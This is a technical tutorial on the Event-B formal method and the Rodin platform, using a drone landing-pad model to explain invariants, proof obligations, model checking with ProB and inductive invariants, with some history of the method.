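# Event-B and Rodin: proving distributed and autonomous systems correct

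## What Event-B and Rodin are for

Event-B is a formal method, a way of describing a system in mathematical notation exact enough that engineers can prove statements about its behavior. The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial created it by reworking his earlier B method. People write Event-B models in Rodin, an open-source program that generates the formulas to be proved (the proof obligations), proves many of them automatically and provides an interactive prover for the rest. Published models describe systems such as a mechanical press, a train network, a routing algorithm and an aircraft landing system.

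An Event-B model usually describes a whole system, with software as one component. *Rodin* (Abrial, Butler and colleagues, 2009) explains that the B method is for developing software, whereas Event-B is for developing systems, and that a system model may include machinery and the software's surroundings.

### States, steps and invariants

Suppose a fleet of drones shares a set of landing pads, and no pad may ever hold two drones at once. To make this requirement exact, an engineer defines the system's state (which drone is on which pad) and its steps (landings and take-offs). An Event-B model has a static part, the context, which names the set of drones and the set of pads and lists the engineer's assumptions about them. Its dynamic part, the machine, contains variables, whose values make up the state, and events, which change those values.

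Each event has a guard, the condition under which it may happen. For a landing, the obvious guard is that the pad is empty. Events are atomic, meaning that each happens completely or not at all, and no two happen at once. When the guards of several events hold at the same time, the model doesn't specify which event happens next. A conclusion that holds for every choice therefore also holds for whatever order the real drones arrive in.

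An invariant is a property that must hold in every reachable state, meaning every state the system can get to from its starting point through some sequence of events. Engineers usually prove an invariant by induction. They show that it holds at the start, and that each event preserves it whenever the event's guard is true. For example, suppose the invariant is that no pad holds two drones. It holds at the start if all drones are in the air. A landing, whose guard requires an empty pad, leaves one drone there, and a take-off only removes a drone. These three arguments cover any number of drones and landings.

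Induction can fail even when the property is true. Suppose the drones consult a board that lists free pads, and the guard for landing is that the board lists the pad. The property "no pad holds two drones" allows the board to list an occupied pad, so the proof for landing fails. The engineer has to find and prove a further invariant, that every pad on the board is empty. For real protocols, this search can be most of the work. In BCS-FACS's formal methods newsletter *FACS FACTS* (2026), Dominique Cansell recalls working with Abrial, his long-time collaborator, on Paxos, a protocol by which computers agree on a value. They almost gave up several times before Cansell found the last invariant in December 2019.

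### Safety and liveness

The drone requirement is a safety property, a guarantee that nothing bad ever happens. Grounding the whole fleet would satisfy it, but the fleet's operators also want liveness, a guarantee that something good eventually happens, such as every drone that asks for a pad getting one. A finite record of a run can show a safety violation, because a collision happens at a definite step, but it can't show a liveness violation, because a drone that is still waiting might get a pad later.

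Invariants express safety directly. For liveness, the basic method provides narrower results, and Hoang's *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method* describes two of them. Convergence means that a group of events cannot run forever. To prove it, the engineer supplies a variant, a natural number or finite set that each of those events must make smaller. In Hoang's example, a club opens and closes courses. Each closing removes at least one course from a finite set of open ones, so only finitely many closings can occur between two openings. Deadlock-freeness means that in every state at least one event can happen.

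A proof that the system never deadlocks and that no drone stays on the pad for good does not guarantee that every drone lands. With three drones and one pad, two could take turns on it forever while the third circles. Ruling that out requires an assumption or a mechanism that gives each drone its turn.

### Proof, testing and model checking

Testing finds faults only in the cases that someone tries. A model checker is more thorough because it systematically searches the states of a model and, if it finds one that breaks the invariant, reports the steps that lead there. But the number of states limits what it can search. Five drones and five pads allow 1,546 arrangements in which no pad holds two drones. Ten of each allow 234,662,231, even before the model includes messages, battery levels or faults.

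Proof does not depend on that count. Rodin does not require sets to be finite, and it verifies models mainly by deduction, with model checking available when the sets are finite. Abrial and colleagues write that the only serious way to analyse a model is to reason about it.

A demonstration of Rodin shows how a failed proof can reveal a modelling error. The model tracks who is inside a building and who is outside, with the invariant that nobody is both. In the first version, the event for entering adds the person to the inside group but does not remove them from the outside group. Rodin leaves one formula unproved, which states that the inside group, with the newcomer added, has no members in common with the outside group. The formula is false because the newcomer is still in the outside group. Once the modeller adds the missing removal, Rodin proves all ten of the model's proof obligations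 automatically.

When a formula remains unproved, the model may contain a mistake or the automatic prover may be too weak. Abrial's *Definition of a Mathematical Language Together with its Proof System in Event-B* calls the model checker ProB a very useful complement to proof, particularly when a proof is going badly, because a counterexample shows that the user has been trying to prove something false.

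A proof covers only the model. If the model treats landing as one indivisible step, while a real drone spends twenty seconds descending, two drones can still collide even if the theorem is correct. So choosing what to model, and in how much detail, matters as much as the proofs.

### Why distributed and autonomous systems are hard

Interleaving is the most familiar difficulty. Suppose each drone checks the pad, claims it and then lands. Two drones can mix these steps in 20 different orders, and in 12 of those both check the pad before either claims it. If neither checks again, both go on to land. Five drones can mix their steps in 168,168,000 orders, and testers see only the few that happen to occur during their tests.

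Partial knowledge makes matters worse, because no component has access to the whole state. *Development of Fault Tolerant MAS with Cooperative Error Recovery by Refinement* (Pereverzeva, Troubitsyna and Laibinis, 2012) models a team of cleaning robots as a multi-agent system (MAS). The territory consists of zones, which consist of sectors. Base stations assign sectors to robots, and each station keeps its own map of the whole territory. When one station sends news of a cleaned sector, another station's map is wrong until the news arrives. The model tolerates this with a one-sided invariant, which requires every station's map to mark all dirty sectors as dirty but allows it to mark a clean sector as dirty for a while. Landing pads need the same asymmetry, because a stale record that shows a free pad as occupied only delays a landing, while one that shows an occupied pad as free may cause two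 drones to collide.

In the cleaning model, a robot can break down in the middle of a task. A base station can also fail, in which case another station takes over its zones and robots. To keep this manageable, Pereverzeva and colleagues make two strong assumptions: stations can detect failures, and messages always arrive intact. If a radio link drops messages, a base station cannot distinguish a broken robot from a working one whose messages were lost, and reassigning the working robot's task may put two robots in the same sector.

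An operator supervising a system can use their judgement to handle rare combinations of faults that the designers did not foresee. The cleaning system has to work without human intervention, so its design must include the recovery rules and be correct for every combination of failures that can trigger them.

### From B to Rodin 3.10

Abrial laid the groundwork for Z, a notation for specifying software in set theory, and then moved on to B, a method for turning a specification into code in proved steps. According to *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020), he developed a "B-tool" under contract to BP and later an entirely new one, Atelier B. B's best-known early application was the safety software of the driverless metro line 14 in Paris, which opened in October 1998. Abrial reports that the development involved 27,800 proofs and 86,000 lines of code in the programming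 language Ada.

Event-B arose because B's rules did not suit the systems that Abrial wanted to describe. In B, each operation of a detailed model had to correspond to exactly one operation of the abstract model, but Abrial had modelled a communications protocol in which one abstract step, the desired outcome, became a series of smaller ones. Michael Butler of the University of Southampton recounts in his tribute for BCS-FACS that Abrial felt this was right but had no formal justification for it. Butler pointed out that one already existed in action systems, a formalism he had worked on in Ralph Back's group in Turku. An action system consists of state variables and guarded actions, and the theory included precise rules for adding intermediate steps and using a variant to show that they end. Event-B took its events from action systems and its typed set theory from B.

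The European Union funded the tool. Butler had expected the RODIN project to connect existing programs, but Abrial persuaded the partners that Event-B needed a new tool, and he assembled a team at ETH Zurich to build it. *Event-B and the Rodin Platform*, the method's official website, lists three projects: RODIN (2004 to 2007), DEPLOY (2008 to 2012), which took the method into industry, and ADVANCE (2011 to 2014). Version 1.0 of the tool appeared in July 2009.

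Abrial died on 26 May 2025, aged 86. Work on the tool has continued with French research funding, and *Rodin 3.10 and its plug-ins*, by Verdier, Voisin and Ait-Sadoune, reports a new version every year. The current release, Rodin 3.10, runs on Windows, Linux and macOS and needs Java 21, according to the *Rodin Platform 3.10 Release Notes*. The notes also warn that older versions cannot open a workspace once 3.10 has opened it, so a team should copy its work before upgrading.

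### The set notation

Event-B represents a fact such as "drone d1 stands on pad p1" as a pair, and the whole record of parked drones as a set of pairs. In the table, the fleet is `DRONE = {d1, d2, d3}` and the record is `at = {d1 ↦ p1, d2 ↦ p3}`. Drone d3, which has no pair, is in the air.

| Term | Notation | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | d1 ↦ p1 | two objects in a fixed order | d1 stands on p1 |
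| Partial function | at ∈ DRONE ⇸ PAD | each drone has at most one pad, and some may have none | d3 has no pad |
| Domain | dom(at) | all the first members of the pairs | {d1, d2}, the parked drones |
| Range | ran(at) | all the second members of the pairs | {p1, p3}, the occupied pads |
| Inverse | at⁻¹ (at∼ in Rodin) | every pair turned round | {p1 ↦ d1, p3 ↦ d2} |
| Partition | partition(DRONE, parked, flying) | the parts make up the whole set and have no member in common | parked = {d1, d2}, flying = {d3} |

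The requirement that no pad ever holds two drones amounts to the condition that at⁻¹ is a partial function too. If d1 and d2 both stood on p1, the record {d1 ↦ p1, d2 ↦ p1} would still be a partial function, since each drone has only one pad. Its inverse would not be, because it would pair p1 with two different drones.

### A claim about scale

In their 2012 work on cleaning robots, Pereverzeva and colleagues wrote that proof, abstraction and decomposition in Event-B offer designers "a scalable support for the development of such complex distributed systems as MAS" (multi-agent systems). This claim, from their introduction to the method, is about what the method's structure should make possible. They illustrate the approach with a single case study and give no measurements to support the claim.

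"Scalable" could refer to the number of agents or to the amount of detail in the model. Event-B handles large numbers of agents almost automatically. The cleaning model has n zones of k sectors and doesn't fix the number of robots, so the same proofs apply to five robots or five thousand.

Adding detail makes a model much harder to prove correct. Every message, failure and recovery rule adds variables, invariants that connect them to the old ones, and proof obligations, some of which a person has to work through by hand. Abstraction should help because designers can prove a property once, in a simple model, and keep it as they add detail. Decomposition should help because they can split a model into parts and prove things about one part without the details of the others. But the parts still have to fit together, and the invariants that connect them could add back most of the work that decomposition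 saves. Proof counts and working hours from systems developed this way can show whether these methods reduce the work overall.

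## Writing the first model and reading its proof obligations

### Deciding what to leave out

A first model should cover only one or two requirements. *Controlling Cars on a Bridge* (Abrial, 2011) develops a controller for a narrow bridge between the mainland and an island. The full system has two traffic lights, four car sensors, a one-way rule and a limit on the number of cars on the bridge and island. The first model has no lights, sensors or bridge. Its only variable counts the cars that have left the mainland, because the limit is the only requirement it covers. Three later models add the one-way rule, the lights and the sensors, in that order. One reason to work this way, according to course slides from IMDEA Software (2025), a research institute in Madrid, is that engineers who start with everything face too many details and interactions at once, and cutting the system into small pieces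 creates new relationships between the pieces.

The requirement for the drones is that no pad ever holds two of them. To express this, the first model, M0, only has to record which drone stands on which pad, so it can leave out battery levels, radio messages, flight paths and the duration of a descent. These omissions make M0 unrealistic in two ways. Landing happens in an instant, and whether a drone may land depends on the true state of the pad, which no drone can know for certain from the air. Later models have to replace both simplifications with something real hardware can do.

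The model has to include the behavior of the surroundings. One of Abrial's requirements, that cars pass only on green, is an assumption about drivers. Without it, no setting of the lights could keep the number of cars within the limit. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of his textbook, describes a train system whose model likewise includes the track equipment and the drivers. M0's events describe what the drones do, so a proof about M0 assumes that they follow the landing rule and does not cover a drone that lands in violation of it.

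### The context

M0 needs a context that names the two kinds of object:

```
CONTEXT C0
SETS  DRONE  PAD
END
```

DRONE and PAD are carrier sets, new types that the engineer introduces. According to Jastram's *Rodin User's Handbook*, a carrier set is never empty, and Event-B assumes nothing else about it without an axiom. C0 has no axioms, so proofs about M0 hold for any nonzero number of drones, even infinitely many.

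Contexts can also contain constants, such as a limit on the number of drones, and axioms about them. Rodin assumes axioms without proof, so contradictory axioms would make everything provable. Each axiom also narrows the range of systems that the proofs cover. For example, if an engineer named the drones with the axiom `partition(DRONE, {d1}, {d2}, {d3})`, every proof that used it would apply only to fleets of three.

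### Variables and invariants

M0 has one variable, `on`, the set of pairs that records which drone stands on which pad. A set of occupied pads would be simpler, but it would not distinguish a pad with two drones from a pad with one, so the requirement would be impossible to state.

The machine has two invariants:

- inv1: `on ∈ DRONE ⇸ PAD`. The record is a partial function, so each drone stands on at most one pad.
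- inv2: `on⁻¹ ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE`. The inverse is a partial function too, so each pad holds at most one drone.

Rodin also uses inv1 to infer the type of `on`, since Event-B has no separate type declarations for variables. One invariant could have replaced the two, using Event-B's symbol for a partial injection, which is a partial function whose inverse is also a function. Keeping them apart is useful because Rodin generates obligations for each, so a failed proof shows which half of the property has the problem.

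### Events, guards and assignments

An event may have parameters, whose values can differ each time the event happens. The event `land` has two, a drone `d` and a pad `p`. It can happen for any values of `d` and `p` that satisfy its guards, so this one event describes every possible landing. The model does not specify which of those values are chosen.

An event's action consists of assignments, which come in three forms. Each has a before-after predicate, a formula relating a variable's old value, `x`, to its new value, `x′`.

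| Assignment | Meaning | Before-after predicate | Possible when |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x := E` | x takes the value E | x′ = E | always |
| `x :∈ S` | x takes some value in the set S | x′ ∈ S | S is not empty |
| `x :∣ P` | x takes some value that satisfies P | P(x, x′) | such a value exists |

The last form is the most general, and the other two are abbreviations of special cases. For this reason, Cataño's *pyeb* (2025), a Python implementation of Event-B's proof rules, leaves out the second form. Cataño also points out that the before-after predicate must cover all the machine's variables. If an event changes only `x` and the machine also has a variable `y`, the full predicate includes `y′ = y`. Without it, the formula would allow `y` to take any value.

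All the assignments in an event take effect at the same moment and use the old values. The pair `x := y` and `y := x` therefore swaps the two variables. Rodin reports an error if two assignments in one event change the same variable.

The complete machine is short:

```
MACHINE M0
SEES C0
VARIABLES  on
INVARIANTS
  inv1:  on ∈ DRONE ⇸ PAD
  inv2:  on⁻¹ ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE
EVENTS
  INITIALISATION
    begin  on := ∅  end

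  land
    any d, p where
      grd1:  d ∉ dom(on)
      grd2:  p ∉ ran(on)
    then  on := on ∪ {d ↦ p}  end

  take_off
    any d, p where
      grd1:  d ↦ p ∈ on
    then  on := on ∖ {d ↦ p}  end
END
```

Initialisation is a special event that has no guards or parameters and cannot refer to old values, since there are none. If the engineer forgets to initialise a variable, Rodin lets it start with any value of its type. For `on`, those values include a record with two drones on one pad, so the invariants would fail in the initial state.

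### The proof obligations as sequents

Rodin writes each proof obligation as a sequent, `H ⊢ G`, meaning that the goal G follows from the hypotheses H. In the obligations below, A stands for the axioms, I for all the invariants together, Iᵢ for one invariant and v for the variables. For an event, x stands for the parameters, G for the guards (no longer the goal) and Q for the before-after predicate. K is the formula that initialisation makes true.

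| Name | Sequent | What a proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| INV, initialisation | A, K(v′) ⊢ Iᵢ(v′) | the invariant holds at the start |
| INV, event | A, I(v), G(x,v), Q(x,v,v′) ⊢ Iᵢ(v′) | the event preserves the invariant |
| FIS | A, I(v), G(x,v) ⊢ ∃v′·Q(x,v,v′) | whenever the guards hold, the action can produce a result |
| WD | A, I(v), earlier guards ⊢ L(formula) | a guard always has a meaning |
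| THM | A, earlier invariants ⊢ theorem | a stated consequence really follows |
| Deadlock-freeness | A, I(v) ⊢ (∃x₁·G₁(x₁,v)) ∨ … ∨ (∃xₙ·Gₙ(xₙ,v)) | some event can always happen |

The reference slides from IMDEA Software (2020) show that the proof obligation for initialisation has no invariants among its hypotheses. This is because there is no earlier state in which they could hold. Refinement and variants add other kinds of obligation.

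Each obligation has a label that identifies its source. For example, `land/inv2/INV` is the obligation to prove that the event `land` preserves the invariant inv2. Rodin often hides obligations that are obviously true, so an engineer who enters M0 may see fewer than the rules imply. The handbook suggests making a hidden obligation visible by temporarily changing the model so that it is no longer trivial to prove.

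**Feasibility (FIS).** M0's FIS obligations are trivial because it uses only the `:=` form, which can always produce a result. If another event reserved a pad for the next arrival with `next :∈ PAD ∖ ran(on)`, its FIS obligation would be to prove that `PAD ∖ ran(on)` is not empty. That is false when every pad is occupied, so the event would need a guard requiring a free pad. Skipping this proof would also undermine the event's INV obligations, because no value of `next` satisfies the before-after predicate when every pad is occupied, and any invariant follows from a false hypothesis.

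**Well-definedness (WD).** The L in the table stands for the condition under which a formula makes sense. Division requires a non-zero divisor, counting the members of a set requires the set to be finite, and `f(a)` requires `f` to be a function with `a` in its domain. If `take_off` had only the parameter `d` and removed the pair `d ↦ on(d)`, the engineer would have to prove that `on` is a function and that `d` is in its domain. The first condition follows from inv1, and a guard `d ∈ dom(on)` would ensure the second.

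*Encoding Event-B Proof Rules in Prolog* (Engels, Gruteser and Leuschel, 2026) gives an example from a model of a Mars rover. The model's safety invariant puts an upper limit on `radiation(rover)`, the radiation level at the rover's position. This limit is meaningful only if `radiation` is a function and the rover's position is in its domain, so both conditions must be proved. They follow from the model, in which `radiation` assigns a number to every position in the field and the rover is in the field.

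The order of the formulas matters here. In Jastram's example, `x ≠ 0 ∧ y ÷ x = 3` always makes sense, but reversing the two conditions leaves `x ≠ 0` to be proved. The same applies to lists of axioms. In the course-club model that Hoang uses, one axiom limits a constant to at most the number of courses, so the axiom that there are finitely many courses has to come before it.

**Theorems (THM).** A theorem is a statement that the engineer adds to the model because it should follow from what is already there. One for M0 might be

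`∀a,b · a ∈ dom(on) ∧ b ∈ dom(on) ∧ a ≠ b ⇒ on(a) ≠ on(b)`

or, in words, two different parked drones are on different pads. To prove it, suppose that `a` and `b` were both on pad `p`. Then `on⁻¹` would contain both `p ↦ a` and `p ↦ b`, and inv2 would force `a = b`. This theorem is a useful check that the rather cryptic inv2 expresses the requirement. Engineers do not have to prove separately that each event preserves it, because it holds wherever the invariants do.

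**Deadlock-freeness.** Rodin does not generate this obligation by itself. Engineers usually write the disjunction of the guards as a theorem after the last invariant, and Rodin then produces a THM obligation for it. For M0 the theorem is

`(∃d,p · d ∉ dom(on) ∧ p ∉ ran(on)) ∨ (∃d,p · d ↦ p ∈ on)`

If any drone is parked, it can take off. If none is parked, any drone can land on any pad, and there is at least one drone and one pad because carrier sets are never empty. In Abrial's bridge model, where the controller limits the number of cars to `d`, the corresponding proof could not be finished at first because it reduced to `0 < d`, which no axiom stated. With a limit of zero, no car could ever leave the mainland, so Abrial added `0 < d` as an axiom.

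### Why the INV obligations cover every run

Every reachable state vₙ is the last in a sequence of states v₀, v₁, …, vₙ that the model passes through, where v₀ is the state that initialisation produces. The initialisation obligations prove that every invariant holds in v₀.

Suppose that every invariant holds in some state vₖ and that an event takes the machine to vₖ₊₁. The event's guards were true in vₖ, since otherwise it could not have happened, and its before-after predicate relates vₖ to vₖ₊₁. These facts and the invariants in vₖ are the hypotheses of the event's INV obligations, so each invariant also holds in vₖ₊₁. Repeating this step n times shows that the invariants hold in vₙ, for any n and any order of events.

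The hypotheses include all the invariants, so a proof about inv2 may use inv1 and a proof about inv1 may use inv2. This is not circular, because the hypotheses concern the state before the event and the goal concerns the state after it. But the argument needs every obligation to be proved, because if one event can break one invariant, none of the invariants is guaranteed after that event.

M0 has two invariants, two events and an initialisation, which makes six INV obligations:

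```
INITIALISATION/inv1/INV
  ⊢ ∅ ∈ DRONE ⇸ PAD

INITIALISATION/inv2/INV
  ⊢ ∅⁻¹ ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE

land/inv1/INV
  on ∈ DRONE ⇸ PAD,  on⁻¹ ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE,
  d ∉ dom(on),  p ∉ ran(on)
  ⊢ on ∪ {d ↦ p} ∈ DRONE ⇸ PAD

land/inv2/INV
  on ∈ DRONE ⇸ PAD,  on⁻¹ ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE,
  d ∉ dom(on),  p ∉ ran(on)
  ⊢ (on ∪ {d ↦ p})⁻¹ ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE

take_off/inv1/INV
  on ∈ DRONE ⇸ PAD,  on⁻¹ ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE,
  d ↦ p ∈ on
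  ⊢ on ∖ {d ↦ p} ∈ DRONE ⇸ PAD

take_off/inv2/INV
  on ∈ DRONE ⇸ PAD,  on⁻¹ ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE,
  d ↦ p ∈ on
  ⊢ (on ∖ {d ↦ p})⁻¹ ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE
```

Rodin has already replaced `on′` with its new value in each goal. The two obligations for initialisation hold because the empty set is a partial function and is its own inverse. The two for `take_off` hold because removing a pair from a partial function leaves a partial function. For `land/inv1/INV`, the new pair could break the invariant only if `d` already had a pad, which grd1 excludes. For `land/inv2/INV`, it could break the invariant only if `p` already had a drone, which grd2 excludes.

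### Deleting a guard

Suppose the engineer forgets grd2. Rodin still needs a guard that gives `p` a type, so the event has the bare condition `p ∈ PAD` instead. The obligation becomes

```
land/inv2/INV
  on ∈ DRONE ⇸ PAD,  on⁻¹ ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE,
  d ∉ dom(on),  p ∈ PAD
  ⊢ on⁻¹ ∪ {p ↦ d} ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE
```

where the goal uses the fact that inverting `on ∪ {d ↦ p}` adds the pair `p ↦ d` to the inverse. A set of pairs is a partial function if no first member goes with two different second members. Two old pairs cannot conflict, because of inv2. The only remaining danger is a conflict between the new pair and an old pair `p ↦ e`, which would mean that some drone `e` is already on the pad. To rule out a conflict, the engineer would have to show that `e = d`. But `e` is parked and, by grd1, `d` is not, so they are different drones. The proof can succeed only if no such `e` exists, and the open goal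 is therefore

`p ∉ ran(on)`

This is the guard the engineer left out. The engineer can also build a counterexample from the sequent. If `on = {d1 ↦ p1}`, `d = d2` and `p = p1`, every hypothesis is true and the goal is false.

Abrial's lecture uses this method to find guards. He first writes the bridge model's two events without guards, so that one adds a car to the count `n` and the other subtracts one. Two of the four preservation proofs then fail. The proof for the adding event needs `n < d` and the proof for the subtracting event needs `0 < n`, so he adds these conditions as guards. *Proof Hints for Event-B* (Hoang, 2012) describes the same cycle as the normal way of working in Rodin, where the user looks to failed proofs for stronger guards or missing invariants.

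Proof obligations reveal only the guards that the invariants need. Suppose `land` used the assignment `on(d) := p`, which replaces the drone's old pad, if it has one, with the new one. All six obligations would then be provable without grd1, but a parked drone could move to another pad without taking off, because no invariant forbids it. Someone would have to read the model or watch it run to notice the problem.

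### False invariants and weak ones

An obligation can also fail because the invariant is false, meaning that some reachable state violates it. "Some pad is always free", or `ran(on) ≠ PAD`, is false in M0 with three drones and three pads, because three landings fill every pad. Adding more invariants cannot fix this, because any invariant that holds in all reachable states also holds in the state with every pad occupied, and so cannot rule it out. The engineer has to drop the claim or change the events.

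An invariant can also be true in every reachable state and still be unprovable by induction. For example, suppose the engineer models the board that lists free pads as a second variable, `free ⊆ PAD`, which initially contains every pad. The guard of `land` changes from `p ∉ ran(on)` to `p ∈ free`. Landing removes the pad from `free`, and taking off puts it back. No pad ever holds two drones in this machine, yet `land/inv2/INV` is unprovable. The open goal is again `p ∉ ran(on)`, and no hypothesis relates `free` to `on`.

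With three drones and three pads, the machine has only 34 reachable states, because the board always lists exactly the empty pads. But 272 combinations of `on` and `free` satisfy the invariants, and in 144 of them a single landing could put two drones on one pad. None of these 144 states is reachable, but the proof still fails because its hypotheses require the state before the landing to satisfy the invariants, not to be reachable.

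The remedy is to add a fact that excludes the bad combinations:

inv3: `free ∩ ran(on) = ∅`

With inv3, `land/inv2/INV` follows because a pad on the board has no drone. Adding inv3 also adds proof obligations, and the one for `take_off` needs inv2. When a drone leaves pad `p` and `p` goes back on the board, the pad is empty only if no second drone was on it. Neither inv2 nor inv3 can be proved without the other, but together with inv1 they form an inductive invariant, one that holds at the start and that every event preserves. The three invariants allow 86 combinations, of which only 34 are reachable. An inductive invariant may allow unreachable states as long as no event leads from them to a state that violates it.

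*CIll* (2026), a paper on generating invariants for model checking, uses the term "counterexample to induction" for a state from which one step breaks the property. It shows that every such state is unreachable when the property is true, because a machine that reached the state could take that step and violate the property. So if a counterexample state is reachable, the invariant is false. If it is unreachable, the invariant may be true but too weak, or it may still be false, because the machine could violate it by another route.

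Event-B models of ordinary programs have the same problem. Slides from IMDEA Software (2022) develop a search for a value `v` in an array `f` of length `n`, in which an index `r` moves right until `f(r) = v`. The engineer knows that `v` is in the array, but this does not prove that `r` stays within it, because the invariants allow a state in which `r` has already passed the only copy of `v`. The program never reaches this state, and the slides rule it out by adding the invariant that `v` is between positions `r` and `n`.

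For distributed protocols, finding the right addition can take several attempts. *Scenario Proofs for Verification of Distributed Protocols* (Ang, Pîrlea and Mathur, 2026) traces such attempts for a protocol that elects a leader in a ring of computers. Each computer sends its ID to the next. A computer passes on an ID larger than its own, discards a smaller one and becomes leader if its own ID comes back. The aim is to prove that at most one computer becomes leader.

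A natural first invariant to add is that, if a computer's own ID is about to reach it, the computer has the largest ID. This is true but not inductive, because the proof fails again one step earlier in the ring. An invariant that no ID gets all the way round would be false, since the largest one does. The proof works with the invariant that, when an ID is on its way to a computer, every computer between its origin and that computer has a smaller ID. Ang and colleagues observe that the counterexamples give little guidance on how to find this invariant. They also argue that the method doesn't match how designers think, because designers explain a protocol by its possible runs and have no reason to consider states that never occur. They propose proving that a set of representative runs covers all the others up to reordering, and then proving safety for the representative runs.

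### Enumeration and proof

A model checker doesn't need an inductive invariant, because it visits only reachable states. In M0 these are easy to count. With n drones and n pads, there are C(n,k) ways to choose k parked drones, C(n,k) ways to choose their pads and k! ways to match them. Summing over k for three drones and three pads gives 1 + 9 + 18 + 6 = 34 states, all reachable because the drones can land one at a time.

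| Drones and pads | States of M0 |
|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 34 |
| 5 and 5 | 1,546 |
| 10 and 10 | 234,662,231 |

Doubling the drones and the pads from five to ten each multiplies the number of states by about 150,000. If each of the ten drones also had a battery level from 0 to 9, the total could grow by another factor of ten billion. The six INV obligations contain no numbers, so their proofs hold however many drones and pads there are.

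Enumeration is still the quicker way to find mistakes in a new model. Without grd2, `land` goes wrong after two events, `land(d1, p1)` and `land(d2, p1)`, and a model checker reports that sequence. The sequence is easier to understand than an open goal, and it shows that the fault is real because it starts from the initial state.

### Running ProB first

ProB, a free and open-source tool that connects to Rodin through a plug-in, can animate an Event-B model as well as check it. In animation, the user picks one possible event at a time and watches the state change, which is a good way to notice a parked drone jumping between pads. According to ProB's *Download* page, the latest stable release is 1.16.1, from 27 August 2026.

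The model checker is most useful as soon as the machine has events, before anyone attempts a proof by hand. ProB's *Consistency Checking* recommends it for early drafts. Two drones and one pad are a good starting size because they are enough to expose the missing guard, and three of each allow most of the interactions in M0. If the checker finds a violation or a deadlock, the engineer can fix the model before spending time on an impossible proof.

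ProB's "no error" result depends on its settings. ProB uses a finite size for each carrier set and limits how many ways it tries each event. With three drones and three pads all free, `land` can happen in nine ways, so a limit below nine would leave some landings untried. An invariant can also hold at one size but not at the next, as with "at most three drones are parked", which passes every check with three drones and fails with four.

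ProB can also test whether an invariant is inductive. ProB's *Constraint Based Checking* describes a search that ignores the initial state and looks for any state that satisfies the invariants but from which a single event breaks them. ProB's *Tutorial Model Checking, Proof and CBC* shows how this differs from ordinary model checking, using a counter that must never exceed 128. One operation halves the counter and the other doubles it if it is below 100. Model checking finds no violation, but the constraint-based search finds that doubling 65 gives 130. The counter never reaches 65. If it starts at 1, for example, it can only be zero or a power of two.

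Running both checks on a small instance helps to diagnose a failed INV obligation:

| Model checking | Single-step search | Diagnosis at this size |
|---|---|---|
| finds a violation | finds a violation | the invariant is false, or an event is wrong |
| finds none after visiting every state | finds a violation | the invariant is true but not inductive |
| finds none after visiting every state | finds none | the invariant is inductive, so the prover may need help |

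When the single-step search finds a violation, the tutorial's advice depends on which part of the step is wrong. If the starting state should be impossible, the engineer should strengthen the invariant. If the event should not be able to happen in that state, it needs a stronger guard, and if it should happen but with a different result, its action needs changing. If the final state is acceptable, the invariant was too strict. In the machine with the board, the search would find a state such as `on = {d1 ↦ p1}` with p1 still listed as free. This starting state should be impossible, so the right change is to add inv3. Restoring the guard `p ∉ ran(on)` would also make the proof succeed, but a drone would again need access to the true state of the pad, and the board would serve no purpose.

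## How Rodin discharges proof obligations

### From the model to the obligation

When an engineer changes a model, Rodin checks it, generates its proof obligations and starts trying to prove them, all in the background. Three components do this. The obligation `land/inv2/INV`, which requires that a landing never puts two drones on one pad, passes through each of them.

The static checker looks for syntax and type errors. If grd2 mistakenly read `p ∉ dom(on)`, `p` would have the type of a drone, and the checker would report a type error in the assignment `on ∪ {d ↦ p}`. It would still pass on the correct parts of the model, so an error in one event doesn't delay proofs about the others.

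The proof obligation generator then builds the sequent. As Abrial and colleagues explain, it rewrites formulas as little as possible, so that engineers can recognise their model in the result, and it does not attempt any proofs. It regenerates all of a machine's obligations at once, because working out which ones a change affects would take longer.

The proof obligation manager stores each obligation with its proof and a status. "Pending" means the proof is missing or incomplete, "reviewed" means someone has accepted the obligation without a full proof, and "discharged" means the proof is complete. The manager runs the automatic provers on new obligations and lets the engineer work by hand on any they fail to discharge.

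### One proof, step by step

A proof in Rodin is a tree of sequents with the obligation at its root. Applying a rule to a sequent reduces proving it to proving zero or more new sequents, its children. A rule that produces no children closes its branch. HYP, for example, applies when the goal is already among the hypotheses. The proof is complete when no branch is open.

Engels and colleagues count 659 rules in the standard list. Of these, 536 are rewrite rules, which replace a formula with an equivalent one (`E + 0` becomes `E`), and 123 are inference rules, which turn one sequent into others. A detailed proof of `land/inv2/INV` needs only a few of them:

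1. Rewrite the goal, `(on ∪ {d ↦ p})⁻¹ ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE`. Inverting a union inverts each part, so the goal becomes `r ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE`, where `r` is short for `on⁻¹ ∪ {p ↦ d}`.
2. Replace "partial function" with its definition. The goal is now `r ∈ PAD ↔ DRONE ∧ (∀x,y,z · x ↦ y ∈ r ∧ x ↦ z ∈ r ⇒ y = z)`. The symbol ↔ stands for relations, which are arbitrary sets of pairs.
3. Split the conjunction into two branches. The branch for `r ∈ PAD ↔ DRONE` closes immediately, because the types guarantee that every pair in `r` consists of a pad and a drone.
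4. In the other branch, take arbitrary `x`, `y` and `z` and move the conditions into the hypotheses. These now include `x ↦ y ∈ r` and `x ↦ z ∈ r`, and the goal is `y = z`.
5. Split into cases. Each of the two pairs is either an old one, from `on⁻¹`, or the new one, `p ↦ d`.
   - If both are old, `y = z` follows from inv2.
   - If both are new, `y` and `z` are both `d`.
   - If only `x ↦ y` is old, then `x` is `p`, so drone `y` is already on pad `p`. This contradicts grd2, which closes the branch.
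   - If only `x ↦ z` is old, the same argument applies to drone `z`.

The proof uses inv2 and grd2 but neither inv1 nor grd1, and Rodin records which hypotheses a proof has used.

Engineers rarely see every step of a Rodin proof, because the simplifier applies many rewrite rules in one step and an external prover can close the whole proof tree with a single node. Engels and colleagues built their own prover partly because their students could not follow such proofs.

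### Reasoners and tactics

In Rodin, small programs called reasoners produce the rules. A reasoner takes a sequent, and sometimes user input, and either fails or returns a rule that applies to it. Tactics control which reasoners run and where. A tactic can repeat another tactic until it fails, apply it to every open branch, or run several in sequence. For example, one tactic could split every conjunction in the open goals and then try HYP on each branch.

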